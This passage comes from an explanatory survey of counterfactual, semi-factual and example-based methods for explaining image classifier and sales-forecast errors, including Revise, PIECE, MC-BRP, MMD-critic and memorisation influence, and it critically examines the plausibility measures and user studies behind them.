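Revise starts from the code of the misclassified image and changes it in small steps. After each step, the decoder generates an image from the new code and the classifier labels it. The search stops when the prediction reaches the target. Because every candidate comes from the decoder, the search cannot add noise that the decoder cannot generate.

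This makes absurd counterfactuals less likely but does not rule them out. Joshi and colleagues designed Revise to advise people whom a bank's program had classed as likely to default. For one client, it suggested a most recent bill of about 2,060 but a six-month maximum of about 1,549, which is impossible. Revise may also return nothing. Delaney and colleagues cite an earlier test in which it failed on 22% of MNIST images. In their own study, it failed on many of 30 misclassified doodles of objects such as pizzas and helicopters, some of them unfinished. When it worked on misclassified digits, the results tended to be well-formed examples of the target class.

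*Clarity* (2022) trains the classifier on the autoencoder's codes and obtains more realistic edits than Revise. This partly meets Browne and Swift's demand for meaningful quantities, because a small change to a well-organised code can alter a whole stroke. But as with making the network robust, the counterfactuals describe the new classifier rather than the original.

### Swapping regions between two images

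A program can also avoid drawing anything new by copying parts of a real image. Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, start from the misclassified image and a second image that the network assigns to the target class. An intermediate layer of the network describes each image as a grid of cells, with a list of numbers for what it detects in each. If $F$ and $F'$ are the grids for the original and the second image, the edited grid is

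$$F^* = (1 - a) \circ F + a \circ PF'$$

Here $a$ contains a 1 for each cell to replace and a 0 for each cell to keep, and $\circ$ means cell-by-cell multiplication. $P$ rearranges the second image's cells, so that a beak on the left of one picture can replace a beak on the right of the other. The program tries every swap of one cell, keeps the one that raises the target's probability most, and repeats until the prediction flips. The bird classifier used a 7 × 7 grid, which gives 49 × 49 = 2,401 swaps to try at the first step. Flipping a prediction took 7.4 swaps on average when the target was a random species and 5.3 when it was a similar one.

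In one of the two mistakes to which Goyal and colleagues apply the method, the classifier labelled a red-winged blackbird as a bronzed cowbird. The best swap copied in a red wing spot from another blackbird, because the spot was not clearly visible in the misclassified photograph. This is more informative than an invisible edit because it suggests that the photograph lacked the evidence the classifier needed. An engineer could test this on other photographs in which the spot is hidden. However, the illustration shows only one swap, which may raise the score of the correct class without correcting the prediction.

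The choice of second image probably doesn't affect the explanation very much. When Goyal and colleagues replaced it with another image of the same class, the method picked the same cell of the original image as the most important 78% of the time. With a different target class, agreement fell to 42%, as expected if the explanation shows why the model didn't predict the target class.

Some of the swaps made no sense, such as one that replaced a bird's head with another bird's legs. *Making Heads or Tails* (2022) favours swaps between corresponding parts, and *Semantic Prioritization in Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Weighted Segmentation* (2025) chooses the most relevant region from each of several images. These restrictions make the explanations easier to read, but they could also hide network behaviour that an engineer might want to know about. The head-to-legs swap was chosen because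 it raised the target's probability more than any other, so the network did respond to it.

### Diffusion methods

Most newer methods use diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images and can create a new image by starting with noise and removing it in many steps. An early method, DiME, uses the classifier's gradients to steer this process towards the target class. As *FiRe* (2026) explains, the classifier needs clean images, but the intermediate ones are noisy. DiME therefore runs extra rounds of noise removal along the way, which is slow, and faster one-step estimates give poorer images. FiRe keeps the noise fixed and uses a model that predicts the clean image directly.

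*MaskDiME* (2026) uses the classifier's gradients to limit the edit to particular regions and needs no further training. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) builds the classifier into the diffusion model and lets users switch human concepts on and off.

Oueslati and colleagues describe the task as finding the minimal change that "would flip the model's prediction", which applies to both right and wrong predictions. A method that does well on this general task may still do poorly on errors, where the starting image may be unusual or incomplete. Chowdhury and colleagues do illustrate their recent method on an error, the checked coat that their network classified as a shirt. Delaney and colleagues' 2022 comparison covers 80 errors but includes only the older methods.

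### Measuring plausibility

Researchers usually check realism by calculation rather than by asking people. Distance from the original is a poor guide. *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals* (2021) illustrates that an adversarial edit can score better on distance than a proper counterfactual because it changes less. Delaney and colleagues therefore also used several other measures. The table gives their results for 50 misclassified digits. CEM is an older method that combines a small change with an autoencoder penalty.

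| Method | Dropout average (higher is better) | Dropout spread (lower is better) | IM1 (lower is better) | Local outlier factor (higher is better) | Substitutability (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | 0.62 | 0.33 | 1.01 | 0.04 | 42.72 |
| CEM | 0.59 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 43.17 |
| Class prototype | 0.66 | 0.30 | 1.01 | 0.08 | 49.25 |
| Revise | 0.33 | 0.23 | 1.04 | 0.32 | 45.76 |

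Revise ranks first on two of these measures and last on two others, so a researcher could make it look like the best or worst method by choosing which measures to report.

Monte Carlo dropout runs the classifier many times with some of its units randomly switched off, and records the average and spread of the target class's probability. A counterfactual that looks like the training images should get a high average and a small spread. But the scores come from the same classifier the counterfactual was made for, so an unrealistic image can still score well if the classifier is confidently wrong about it. The spread can also mislead when read alone. On the doodles, Revise had by far the smallest spread, 0.03, but apparently because the classifier consistently gave the target class a low probability. The average was only 0.16, below the 0.2 expected from an even guess among the five classes.

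IM1, which Van Looveren and Klaise introduced, uses two more autoencoders, one trained only on the target class $t$ and one only on the class $c$ that the classifier originally predicted:

$$\mathrm{IM1} = \frac{\lVert x' - AE_t(x')\rVert^2}{\lVert x' - AE_c(x')\rVert^2 + \epsilon}$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. A value below 1 means that the target-class autoencoder rebuilds the image better. Since IM1 is a ratio, an image can score well even if both autoencoders rebuild it badly. *DA-DGCEx* (2021) shows counterfactuals from the prototype method that got much lower IM1 values than its own, although they looked less realistic. That judgement favours the paper's own method, but *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals* also found that IM1 can mislead for single images and recommends using it only for averages over many. A companion measure, IM2, also gave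 a misleading result when it rated an almost completely black image above a proper 8.

The local outlier factor compares how densely other examples surround an image with how densely they surround its neighbours. In the version that Delaney and colleagues use, higher values mean that the image fits in better. Density alone doesn't show which class the neighbours belong to, so a counterfactual meant as an 8 could score well by resembling ordinary 3s. The method also compares images by their pixels, so two similar 8s can count as far apart if one is slightly further to the left.

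Substitutability measures how well the counterfactuals could replace real training data. Delaney and colleagues used the 50 counterfactuals from each method to train a classifier that gives each test digit the label of the most similar training image. They compared its accuracy with the 75.57% it reaches when trained on 50 well-chosen real digits. A score of 50 means half that accuracy. The score describes the whole set, so it can't identify a bad counterfactual within it.

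When a prediction is wrong, a measure of how well the edited image represents its class also cannot show whether the edit added anything to the explanation. A misclassified 8 is a real 8, so an invisible edit leaves a usable training example of an 8. This may be why the smallest-change search scored only 6.5 points below the best method while altering almost nothing that a person could see.

### Plausibility against faithfulness

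We know that the pixel changes to the misclassified 8 correct the prediction because the classifier itself returned 8 for the edited image, with no second model involved. Unfortunately, the changes are invisible to people, who therefore can't interpret them as an explanation.

A realistic counterfactual also gets the target prediction, but a generator or an encoder helps determine what it looks like. Van Looveren and Klaise got their most realistic counterfactuals, as measured by IM1, from a search in which the classifier had little influence on their content. For this search, they removed the prediction term from the loss. They still used the classifier to sort the training images and detect when the prediction had flipped, but the prototype and distance terms determined how the image changed. This gave the best average IM1, 1.10, compared with 1.16 when the prediction term was present and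 1.56 for the plain smallest-change search.

Suppose a generator turns the misclassified 8 into a neater one by closing a loop, thickening the lines and straightening the figure. Closing the loop may have been enough to correct the prediction. The generator made the other changes because closed loops, thick lines and upright figures tended to occur together in its training data. An engineer can check which changes were needed by undoing them one at a time and rerunning the classifier. If the prediction is still 8 when the lines are thin, thickening them was not necessary.

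With Revise, it is also worth classifying the rebuilt image before the search begins. An autoencoder rarely reproduces its input exactly, and encoding and decoding an odd 8 may make it look more normal. If the classifier already returns 8 for the rebuilt image, the autoencoder corrected the error, not the search.

Generators can also leave out features that the classifier uses. If a classifier relies on a faint texture that the decoder smooths away, no image from that decoder can show the texture changing. The search may then change a visible feature that also affects the prediction, and the engineer would fix the wrong thing. A smallest-change search could alter the texture directly, but the engineer might not recognise it in the result.

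Some recent work uses the classifier's uncertainty to decide which counterfactuals to trust. *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defines plausibility as low epistemic uncertainty (uncertainty from having seen too little data) and finds that this criterion does better on plausibility than criteria that ignore epistemic uncertainty. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) withholds an explanation when epistemic uncertainty is too high for the original case. In its MNIST example, the counterfactual for the test digit with the most uncertain prediction makes no sense. This rule would avoid some meaningless counterfactuals, but classifiers often make mistakes on unfamiliar images, so it would also leave many errors without an explanation.

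## How does making unusual features normal explain an error?

The searches described so far mostly start from the prediction and look for a nearby input that changes it. PIECE (PlausIble Exceptionality-based Contrastive Explanations), which Kenny and Keane based on the exceptionality effect, starts by finding latent features of the misclassified image that are unusual for the correct class. It then sets them to normal values and draws an image to match. For the 8 that the network classified as a 3, the target class is 8, so PIECE compares the image with other 8s.

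### Finding the unusual features

Each latent feature is the output of one neuron near the end of the network. These neurons use a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so a neuron is either silent (its output is exactly zero) or active (its output is positive). A bell curve describes these outputs badly because so many of them are zero.

PIECE uses a hurdle model instead, which has one part for whether the neuron is active and another for how active it is. Aryal and Keane (2024), in *Even-Ifs From If-Onlys*, write the model out. With $z_i$ for the value of latent feature $i$, it is

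$$p(z_i) = (1 - \theta_i)\,\delta(z_i) + \theta_i\, f_i(z_i)$$

$\theta_i$ is the probability that the neuron is active for an image of the target class, and $f_i$ is the distribution of its values when it is active. $\delta(z_i)$ is 1 if the neuron is inactive and 0 otherwise. PIECE estimates $\theta_i$ and $f_i$ from the training images that the network assigns to the target class.

A neuron's value counts as exceptional if its probability is below 0.05. The neuron may be silent when it is nearly always active for the target class, or active when it is nearly always silent. It may also be active, as expected, but at an improbable level.

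Suppose a neuron is active in 970 of the 1,000 training images that the network classifies as 8, but inactive for the misclassified 8. The probability that it is inactive is 0.03, so PIECE flags it. If the neuron had been active in only 940 of the images, the probability would have been 0.06, and PIECE would not have flagged it.

A feature can fall below the threshold for being exceptional even when the prediction is correct. If each of the 100 latent features in an image of an ordinary 8 has a one-in-twenty chance of falling below it, about five will be exceptional. Finding exceptional features in a misclassified image is therefore weak evidence that they caused the mistake, unless changing them also changes the prediction.

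### Replacing them

According to *Learning Analogies between Classes to Create Counterfactual Explanations* (Ye, Leake and colleagues, 2024), PIECE replaces an exceptional value with the value expected for the correct class, but only if doing so raises the network's score for that class. For example, an 8 might have an unusually strong sign of being an 8, and making that sign normal would push the image further towards 3.

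Suppose the silent neuron has a weight of 0.8 in the score for 8, and its average value when active is 1.4. It adds nothing to the score while silent, so setting it to 1.4 adds 0.8 × 1.4 = 1.12. This average leaves out the images in which the neuron is silent, but including them would only lower it to 0.97 × 1.4 = 1.36. PIECE flags silence only in neurons that are active more than 95% of the time, so the two averages always differ by less than 5%.

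Kenny and Keane's Algorithm 1, the step-by-step procedure, doesn't quite match the rule in their text. For neurons with a positive weight, it also allows replacements that don't necessarily raise the score. For example, if a neuron with a weight of 0.8 had an unusually high value of 3, moving it down to 1.4 would lower the score for 8 by 1.28. Anyone reimplementing PIECE should check the sign of each change instead of following Algorithm 1 literally.

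A subtler problem is that the rule considers only the score for the correct class, while the prediction depends on which class scores higher. The neuron also affects the score for 3. If its weight there is 0.2, setting the neuron to 1.4 adds 0.28 to the score for 3, and 8 gains 0.84 on 3. If the weight is 0.9, the score for 3 rises by 1.26 and 8 falls further behind. A replacement can therefore satisfy the rule and still make the error harder to correct. The other replacements may offset this, but an engineer who wants to know which features mattered should look at the difference between the two scores.

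### Drawing the result

The procedure so far gives a list of numbers that nobody can read. To turn it into a picture, PIECE uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), whose generator learns to draw images that a second network can't tell from real ones. The generator starts from a code, and different codes give different images. PIECE first finds a code whose image closely matches the misclassified 8. It then adjusts the code until the image has roughly the modified latent features:

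$$u' = \arg\min_u \lVert C(G(u)) - z' \rVert^2$$

In this formula, $G(u)$ is the image drawn from code $u$, $C$ gives the latent features that the classifier computes from an image, and $z'$ is the modified list. The counterfactual is $G(u')$. An earlier version of PIECE had no generator and instead retrieved the training image closest to the modified one, according to Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021) in *Twin Systems for DeepCBR*.

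The generator matches both the original image and the modified features only approximately. It may not be able to reproduce an odd 8 exactly, so part of the visible difference between the original and the counterfactual can come from redrawing it. Ye and colleagues therefore show the generator's copy of the original next to the counterfactual. PIECE also changes each feature separately, and there may be no image that has all the new values at once. So the classifier must be run on the finished image, even if the modified values already give the right answer.

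### What the network treats as normal

PIECE aims to explain the network, so its reference group is the images that the network classifies as 8s, whatever their labels. Using the images labelled 8 instead would probably make little difference on MNIST. In *Does Target Class Matter?*, Kareem, Bosman and colleagues (2026) trained a network of Kenny and Keane's design that classified about 99% of the test digits correctly, so the two groups would be almost the same. The choice matters much more when a network makes the same mistake repeatedly.

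For example, suppose that 100 of 1,000 training images labelled 8 have an open upper loop, and that the network classifies those 100 as 3s and only the other 900 as 8s. One neuron is inactive for all 100 open-loop images and for nine of the other 900. It is inactive for 10.9% of the images labelled 8, which is not exceptional, but for only 1% of the images the network classifies as 8s. Using the second group for comparison, PIECE would flag the neuron's inactivity in a misclassified open-loop 8 and might close the loop.

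That would be a good explanation of the network, which does seem to require a closed loop, but a misleading description of the digit. Someone who reads that the 8 was "unusual" will probably blame the handwriting, although one 8 in ten looks like that. An engineer can guard against this by repeating the comparison with the images labelled 8. If a value is exceptional only among the images the network classifies as 8, the network probably recognizes too narrow a range of 8s.

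A systematic error can also leave PIECE with no features to change. The second classifier in the pear example, with a constant of −10, rejects about 70% of pears, including the perfectly average one. The pears it accepts have an average elongation of about 3.8 and greenness of about 3.6, compared with 3 for both among all pears. But about 6.5% of the accepted pears are at least as round as the average pear, and about 24% are at least as pale. Both proportions are above the 0.05 threshold, so a method that changes only exceptional features would not change the average pear.

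### Stopping early

Kenny and Keane get semi-factuals from the same procedure. PIECE changes the exceptional features in order, starting with the most exceptional, and checks the network's prediction after each change. The last version before the prediction flips is the semi-factual. Keane and colleagues describe it as showing the "headroom" in a feature. Their example is an altered 9 that the network still correctly classifies as a 9, but the procedure works the same way for an error.

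Suppose the score for 8 is 1.5 below the score for 3, and PIECE has three features to change. It changes them in order of exceptionality, closing the gap by 0.84, 0.4 and 0.6. After the first change, 3 leads by 0.66, and after the second it leads by 0.26. The third puts 8 ahead by 0.34. The semi-factual is the image after two changes, and the explanation would be "even if these two features had been normal, the network would still have returned 3".

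This is true, but the two features still mattered. Changing them together closed 1.24 of the 1.5 gap, and the third change alone would not have corrected the prediction. A semi-factual that stops just short of the boundary shows that the changes so far were not enough. To find out whether they were irrelevant, one has to check how much the scores moved.

The result also depends on the ranking. If the change worth 0.6 came first and the one worth 0.84 came last, the semi-factual would contain a different pair of changes. Ranking by exceptionality is reasonable for a method based on exceptions, but another ranking would give an equally valid "even if" statement about the same error.

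### The original tests

Kenny and Keane tested PIECE on 163 MNIST digits and on 60 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The networks had misclassified 41 of the digits and 30 of the photographs. Two of the methods they compared with PIECE also used a generator. Min-Edit searches the generator's codes for an image that gets the target prediction and stops once the prediction flips. C-Min-Edit also tries to keep the latent features close to the original's. These two are good comparisons, since a method without a generator could lose simply because it produces worse images.

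PIECE generally did best on the plausibility measures, except for IM1 on CIFAR-10, where the scores were nearly tied. In the 2020 preprint, Kenny and Keane conclude that PIECE produces the most plausible counterfactuals. In the version published in 2021, they claim only that its counterfactuals are "highly plausible" and that its semi-factuals are the best.

The study didn't include a test with people, so it provides no evidence that anyone understands a mistake better after seeing a more normal 8, even though the idea for the method came from research on how people think.

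### Do the measures favour class averages?

PIECE replaces all the exceptional values that count against the target class, which can take the image well past the decision boundary. Min-Edit stops at the boundary, where the two leading classes have nearly equal scores, so the target class must have a probability of about 0.5 if no third class is close. Monte Carlo dropout gives better scores to confident predictions, so PIECE has an advantage on this measure regardless of how the images look. Moving features to their class averages should also bring an image closer to the bulk of the training images, which would improve its score on another of the measures.

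Ye and colleagues ran an experiment that helps to separate the choice of features from the size of the change. They used the misclassified digits from Kenny and Keane's study and added a version called PIECE-step, which changes the exceptional features one at a time and stops as soon as the network returns the correct class. They also tested C2C, which chooses features differently. It trains a second network to recognise typical differences between two classes, then changes the features that matter most to those differences. C2C changes as many features as PIECE and also sets them to their expected values, while C2C-step stops at the boundary.

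| Method | Where it stops | Distance to nearest training image | IM1 | IM2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIECE | After all selected changes | 0.411 | 3.005 | 0.064 |
| C2C | After all selected changes | 0.626 | 2.338 | 0.064 |
| PIECE-step | At the boundary | 1.029 | 2.227 | 0.072 |
| C2C-step | At the boundary | 1.014 | 2.607 | 0.073 |
| Min-Edit | At the boundary | 1.066 | 3.897 | 0.067 |

Lower is better for all three scores. When PIECE stops at the boundary, it loses almost all of its advantage over Min-Edit in distance to the nearest training image, and it does worse than Min-Edit on IM2. This suggests that most of PIECE's lead on those measures comes from going past the boundary rather than from choosing exceptional features. C2C's results also support this, since it does fairly well without using exceptionality.

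On IM1, by contrast, PIECE-step has the best score of the five, better than full PIECE, so the choice of features may help there. But all the averages are above 2, which would normally mean that the autoencoder for the original class rebuilds the images better than the one for the target class. A few images with very large ratios could have raised the averages, and with only 41 images the ranking is weak evidence.

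The dropout results are harder to interpret because Ye and colleagues report averages from 395 to 90,591, which cannot be probabilities. If their order is still meaningful, full PIECE has the highest average, as expected, but also the largest spread, which should be low. PIECE-step has a lower average than Min-Edit.

A fairer test would also let Min-Edit continue past the decision boundary until the network was as confident about its images as about PIECE's. If the two methods then scored about the same, focusing on exceptional features would add little to plausibility. It could still help in deciding what to tell people, but plausibility measures can't show that.

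Going past the decision boundary is useful because an image just across it may look no different from the original, but the counterfactual then includes changes that weren't needed to alter the prediction. Ye and colleagues suggest reading one of PIECE's images, a tidied-up 7, as showing what is required for the network to classify the digit as a 7. That overstates the requirement, since PIECE-step gets the same prediction without necessarily changing every exceptional feature. Looking at the images from both methods would show an engineer what was enough to correct the error and how the network represents a typical member of the class.

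### Trying every target class

Kareem and colleagues tested PIECE and four other methods on every possible target class, not only the correct label, using 100 images, six networks trained on MNIST and three trained on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, PIECE produced a counterfactual for only 27% of the image-target pairs, compared with 62% for Min-Edit and 69% for C-Min-Edit. On CIFAR-10, PIECE produced one for 75% of the pairs, compared with 98% for Min-Edit and 99% for C-Min-Edit.

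Kareem and colleagues blame failures across the methods on timeouts, restricted search spaces and problems with the implementations. PIECE's search is restricted by design because it can change only exceptional features, which may sometimes not be enough to flip the prediction. The low figure for MNIST probably understates how well PIECE explains errors. A misread 8 already has much in common with other 8s, so it should be easier to alter it to be read as an 8 than as a 1.

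When the methods succeeded, their plausibility scores were close. The average IM1 on MNIST was 3.03 for PIECE and 3.46 for Min-Edit, but both standard deviations were above 10. On CIFAR-10, the averages were 1.04 and 1.05, nearly tied as in the original study. These averages cover only the successful counterfactuals, so PIECE's come from a smaller and possibly easier set of cases.

The same study also found that plausibility measures often disagree. The prototype method had by far the best IM1 on MNIST, at 1.08, but one of its images had a checkerboard pattern in one corner, which no handwritten digit would have. Kareem and colleagues propose catching such images with Moran's I, a statistic from geography that is high when neighbouring pixels have similar values. The prototype method averaged 0.50, while the other four scored about 0.7. Moran's I can expose scattered pixels, but a smooth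 blob would also score well, so it is better for rejecting bad images than for choosing the best one.

### Semi-factuals after PIECE

PIECE reaches a semi-factual on the way to a counterfactual. In their 2024 study, Aryal and Keane asked whether finding a semi-factual requires a counterfactual as a guide. They compared four methods that use one, including PIECE, with four that don't, on seven datasets of tables such as loan records. They had to adapt PIECE, so they fitted a gamma distribution (a skewed curve for positive values) to the training data.

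Neither group was consistently better. Most Distant Neighbour, a simple unguided method, had the best average rank. It picks a real example of the same class that shares many features with the case but differs greatly on at least one. PIECE tended to change very few features, with an average sparsity score of 0.84, where 1 means a single changed feature. But its semi-factuals, which are supposed to be far from the original case, stayed closer to it than those of every other method except one. This may be because PIECE changes only exceptional values. If a case has few of them, PIECE can make few changes before it runs out of features or crosses the boundary.

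Aryal and Keane also found that methods that select real examples gave more plausible semi-factuals than methods that generate new ones. But tables are different from images, and a real digit that differs in many ways from the original would be harder to interpret than a loan record with one changed entry. Aryal and Keane say the field badly needs more user studies, and the few so far have design flaws.

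Eoin Kenny and Weipeng Huang argued in 2023 that semi-factuals are most useful for good outcomes, because they can show a customer a better deal that would still go through. Their method, S-GEN, looks for semi-factuals with the largest gain for the customer. This use doesn't obviously carry over to a misclassified digit, because a change that leaves the wrong answer in place benefits nobody and is useful only as a clue to the error.

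Aryal and Keane's 2026 method, informative semi-factuals, comes closer to explaining why the prediction holds. In one of their examples, a bank accepts Mark's request for a $20,000 loan and would have accepted even $65,000. The program changes the loan amount in small steps and calculates at each step how much every feature contributes to the decision. As the loan grows, the amount contributes less to acceptance and Mark's credit score contributes more, even though the score stays at 550. The resulting explanation is that Mark could have borrowed $65,000 because his credit score is fair.

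Aryal and Keane found this seesaw pattern in 89% of about 10,000 of the best semi-factuals from earlier methods, including PIECE. The pattern can occur only when the effect of one feature depends on the others, as in the random forest they used and in most neural networks. It would not occur in the pear classifier, where an unchanged feature always adds the same amount to the score.

Aryal and Keane also asked 15 people to choose the more useful explanation in 32 loan scenarios. The participants preferred the version with the extra feature 69% of the time when the bank had accepted the loan and 80% when it had refused. This shows that people like to be given a reason, but not that the reason helped them predict or correct the program's decisions. The scenarios also weren't about errors. For an 8 misread as a 3, the equivalent would be to say which other feature kept the prediction at 3 while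 a stroke changed, which might help an engineer decide where to look next. Aryal and Keane leave images to future work.

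## What do unusual inputs and outlying training cases show?

Like Kenny and Keane, Lucic and colleagues attribute errors to unusual features. They checked this assumption by counting how often a store was just as unusual when the sales forecast was good. Exceptions can also occur in the training data, where a single odd example may determine how a model classifies a later one.

### Ranges for a reasonable forecast

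Lucic and colleagues developed their method, Monte Carlo Bounds for Reasonable Predictions (MC-BRP), for analysts at Ahold Delhaize, a large Dutch retailer. The model forecasts a store's monthly sales from 45 features, such as floor area and advertising costs. The researchers trained it on data from 2010 to 2013 and tested it on 12,239 records from 2014 and 2015.

A digit classifier is either right or wrong, but a sales forecast is nearly always off by something, so MC-BRP needs a rule for what counts as a mistake. It uses Tukey's fences, a standard test for outliers. Let $Q_1$ be the value that a quarter of the forecast errors fall below, and $Q_3$ the value that three quarters fall below. An error $\epsilon$ is large if

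$$\epsilon > Q_3 + 1.5\,(Q_3 - Q_1)$$

If $Q_1$ were 100,000 and $Q_3$ were 300,000, any error above 600,000 would count as large. The rule compares the model's errors only with each other, so an error can count as large without costing the retailer much.

To explain a large error, the program uses LIME, a popular method, to find the five features that matter most to the forecast. It then changes one feature at a time, trying 10,000 random values for each from within Tukey's fences for the stores with reasonable forecasts. Users see a "reasonable range" for each feature, which is the average of the replacements that made the error small enough, plus or minus one standard deviation. They also see whether sales rise or fall with the feature.

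The reasonable range leaves out many of the values that worked, about 32% if they follow a bell curve and about 42% if they are spread evenly. A value outside the range can therefore still give a reasonable forecast.

LIME picked nearly the same features for good and bad forecasts, so its choice of features was no help by itself. The figure for advertising costs, for example, was 18.8% among large errors and 18.7% among reasonable forecasts. MC-BRP adds the ranges to LIME's choice of features.

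### An unusually large store

Lucic and colleagues give the explanation for one store with a large error. Sales tend to rise with each of the five features.

| Feature | Value | Reasonable range |
|---|---|---|
| Total contract hours | 9,628 | 4,140 to 6,565 |
| Advertising costs | 18,160.67 | 8,290 to 15,322 |
| Number of transactions | 97,332 | 51,219 to 75,600 |
| Headcount | 226 | 95 to 153 |
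| Floor area | 2,013.6 | 972 to 1,725 |

Every value is above its range. Lower values would reduce the forecast, so it was probably too high. But the five exceptions may all reflect the shop's size, since a big shop tends to have more staff, contract hours and customers. The program also changes one feature at a time, so the table lists five separate corrections rather than one combined correction. Some of them describe shops that may not exist, such as one with half the floor area but the same 97,332 transactions.

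Changing the inputs can also change the correct answer for sales forecasts. Closing the loop of a misread 8 leaves the correct label at 8, but a shop with half the floor area would probably sell less. MC-BRP compares each new forecast with the original shop's sales, so its counterfactual is a set of inputs that would have led the model to the right number for that shop. This doesn't show that the model handles smaller shops better, which an analyst would need to check separately.

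### Unusual stores with good forecasts

Lucic and colleagues generated explanations for the whole test set, including the reasonable forecasts. All five top features were outside their ranges in 48% of the large errors, but also in 24% of the reasonable forecasts. They conclude that the method is "at least somewhat able to distinguish" the two.

Large errors made up only 4% of the cases, which makes the result less impressive. Out of 10,000 forecasts, 400 would be large errors and 9,600 would be reasonable. The pattern would appear in 48% of the 400, or 192, and in 24% of the 9,600, or 2,304. The chance that a forecast with the pattern is a large error is therefore

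$$\frac{192}{192 + 2304} \approx 0.077$$

or about 8%. That is nearly double the 4% for forecasts in general, but the model still does reasonably well on about 92% of the stores that are unusual in all five ways. The other 52% of large errors don't show the full pattern at all.

After reading the table, an analyst might ask why the model got this unusual store wrong when it got most other unusual stores right. This is Miller's second kind of contrastive question. The ranges can't explain the difference, because the other stores were outside their ranges too. Something else must separate them, perhaps a feature outside the top five or an event that no feature records.

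Lucic and colleagues suggest withholding a model's forecast when the feature values are unusual. Doing so whenever all five values were out of range would avoid nearly half of the large errors but would also remove a quarter of all forecasts.

### What 75 people made of the ranges

The user study included 75 people from Ahold Delhaize and the University of Amsterdam. The 44 in the treatment group saw MC-BRP explanations, and the 31 in the control group saw none. The treatment group answered three questions. Two asked them to predict, from a store's values and the explanation, whether the forecast would have a large error, and 84.1% answered correctly on each. The third told them the outcome and asked how to change the inputs to get a reasonable forecast, and 75.0% answered correctly. The paper's conclusion reports these scores as 84.5% and 76.2%, but no number of correct answers out of 44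 gives 76.2%, while 33 out of 44 gives exactly 75.0%.

The scores show that most people could read the table. They could answer the first two questions by checking whether the values were inside the ranges. Someone who applied that rule at work and expected a large error whenever all five values were out of range would be wrong about 92% of the time.

The treatment group agreed more than the control group that they understood why the model makes large errors. The groups did not differ significantly in how much they trusted the model, supported using it or thought its output mostly reasonable. Because the control group received no explanation, we can't tell whether the ranges themselves improved people's sense of understanding or whether any plausible table would have done so. The lack of a significant difference in trust is easier to explain, because nothing in the explanations gave people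 a reason to trust the model more.

### Examples that the prototypes miss

Researchers can search a dataset for unusual examples before a model makes a mistake. *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!* (Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, 2016) describes a program called MMD-critic that summarises a dataset with a small set of typical examples, called prototypes, and then adds "criticisms", which are examples that the prototypes represent badly.

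Jitkrittum (2017), in slides that present the paper to a journal club, writes out how the program finds criticisms. Let $k(x, x')$ be the similarity of two examples, which is 1 if they are identical and close to 0 if they have little in common. For a dataset of $n$ examples $x_i$ and a set of $m$ prototypes $p_j$, the program calculates

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} k(x, x_i) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} k(x, p_j)$$

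The first term measures how crowded the dataset is around $x$, and the second measures how crowded the prototypes are there. A criticism is an example for which the two differ widely. An extra term rewards variety, so that the program doesn't choose criticisms that all look alike.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 images of 8s have the same open upper loop and that no prototype looks like them. For each of these images, $f$ is about 50/1,000 = 0.05. For a smudged 8 that resembles nothing else in the dataset, it is only 1/1,000 = 0.001. An image from a neglected group therefore scores higher than a lone outlier, although the term for variety may lead the program to choose the smudged 8 once it has chosen one open-loop 8. In a test on photographs of dogs, the criticisms included dogs in costumes, which Kim and colleagues describe as unusual but potentially frequent.

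Finding a neglected group is useful because, if a misclassified 8 looks like the criticisms, the engineer can suspect that the network saw too few 8s of that kind. But MMD-critic doesn't use the classifier's predictions, so it can't show that the group affected any of them. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) overlooks this when it infers from CIFAR-10 criticisms showing planes on white backgrounds that a sky background is important for the plane class. The criticisms suggest that most planes in the dataset are in the sky, but not that a classifier relies on the sky.

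Kim and colleagues also ran a pilot study in which four people sorted new pictures into groups such as red fox and kit fox. According to Jitkrittum's slides, participants were right 87.5% of the time with prototypes and criticisms, 75% with prototypes alone and 55% with the same number of random examples. With four participants and standard deviations of 20 to 41 points, the difference between 87.5% and 75% is very weak evidence that adding criticisms helped.

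### Taking one example out

Leave-one-out retraining tests a counterfactual about the data by removing a single training example, training the model again and comparing the predictions. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, define the influence of training example $i$ on test example $j$ as

$$\mathrm{infl}(i, j) = \Pr[\,j \text{ correct} \mid \text{trained with } i\,] - \Pr[\,j \text{ correct} \mid \text{trained without } i\,]$$

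The definition uses probabilities because training involves chance. A network starts from random weights, so two networks trained on the same data can label an odd image differently. A training example's memorisation score is its influence on itself. A high score means the network gives the example its label only because it was trained on that example.

Averaging out the randomness takes many training runs per example, which would mean millions of runs for a dataset of 50,000. Feldman and Zhang instead trained 4,000 networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, giving each network a random 70% of the training images. Each image was therefore used to train about 2,800 networks and left out for about 1,200. If the networks trained on it classify a test image correctly 85% of the time, and the others 50% of the time, its influence on that test image is 0.35. The same 4,000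 networks can be used to estimate influence for every pair of training and test images.

They then looked for pairs in which a memorised training image raised the chance of a correct prediction for a test image of the same class by at least 0.15. They found 1,641 such pairs in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The pairs included 1,462 test images, or 2.9% of the test set, and 1,298 of those depended this strongly on only one training image. On CIFAR-100, they removed all the training images in such pairs and retrained the network. Accuracy on the affected test images, which looked like the removed ones, fell from 72.1% to 45.4%. These test images accounted for nearly all of the drop in overall accuracy, from 76.1% to 73.5%.

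Some of the pairs are artefacts, since influences above 0.4 nearly always came from near-duplicates or from photographs taken in the same session. But more than 80% of the pairs had influences below 0.4, and in most of those the two pictures looked very similar but did not come from the same session. MNIST, which has less variety and more examples per class, had only 35 pairs.

These pairs mainly explain correct predictions. The network classifies the test image correctly because one odd training image resembles it, and often gets it wrong if that training image is removed. When a network misclassifies an unusual image, the training set probably lacked a similar one. Ranking the existing training images can't identify a missing one, so an engineer who suspects a gap has to collect similar images, add them and retrain.

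### Why networks memorise rare examples

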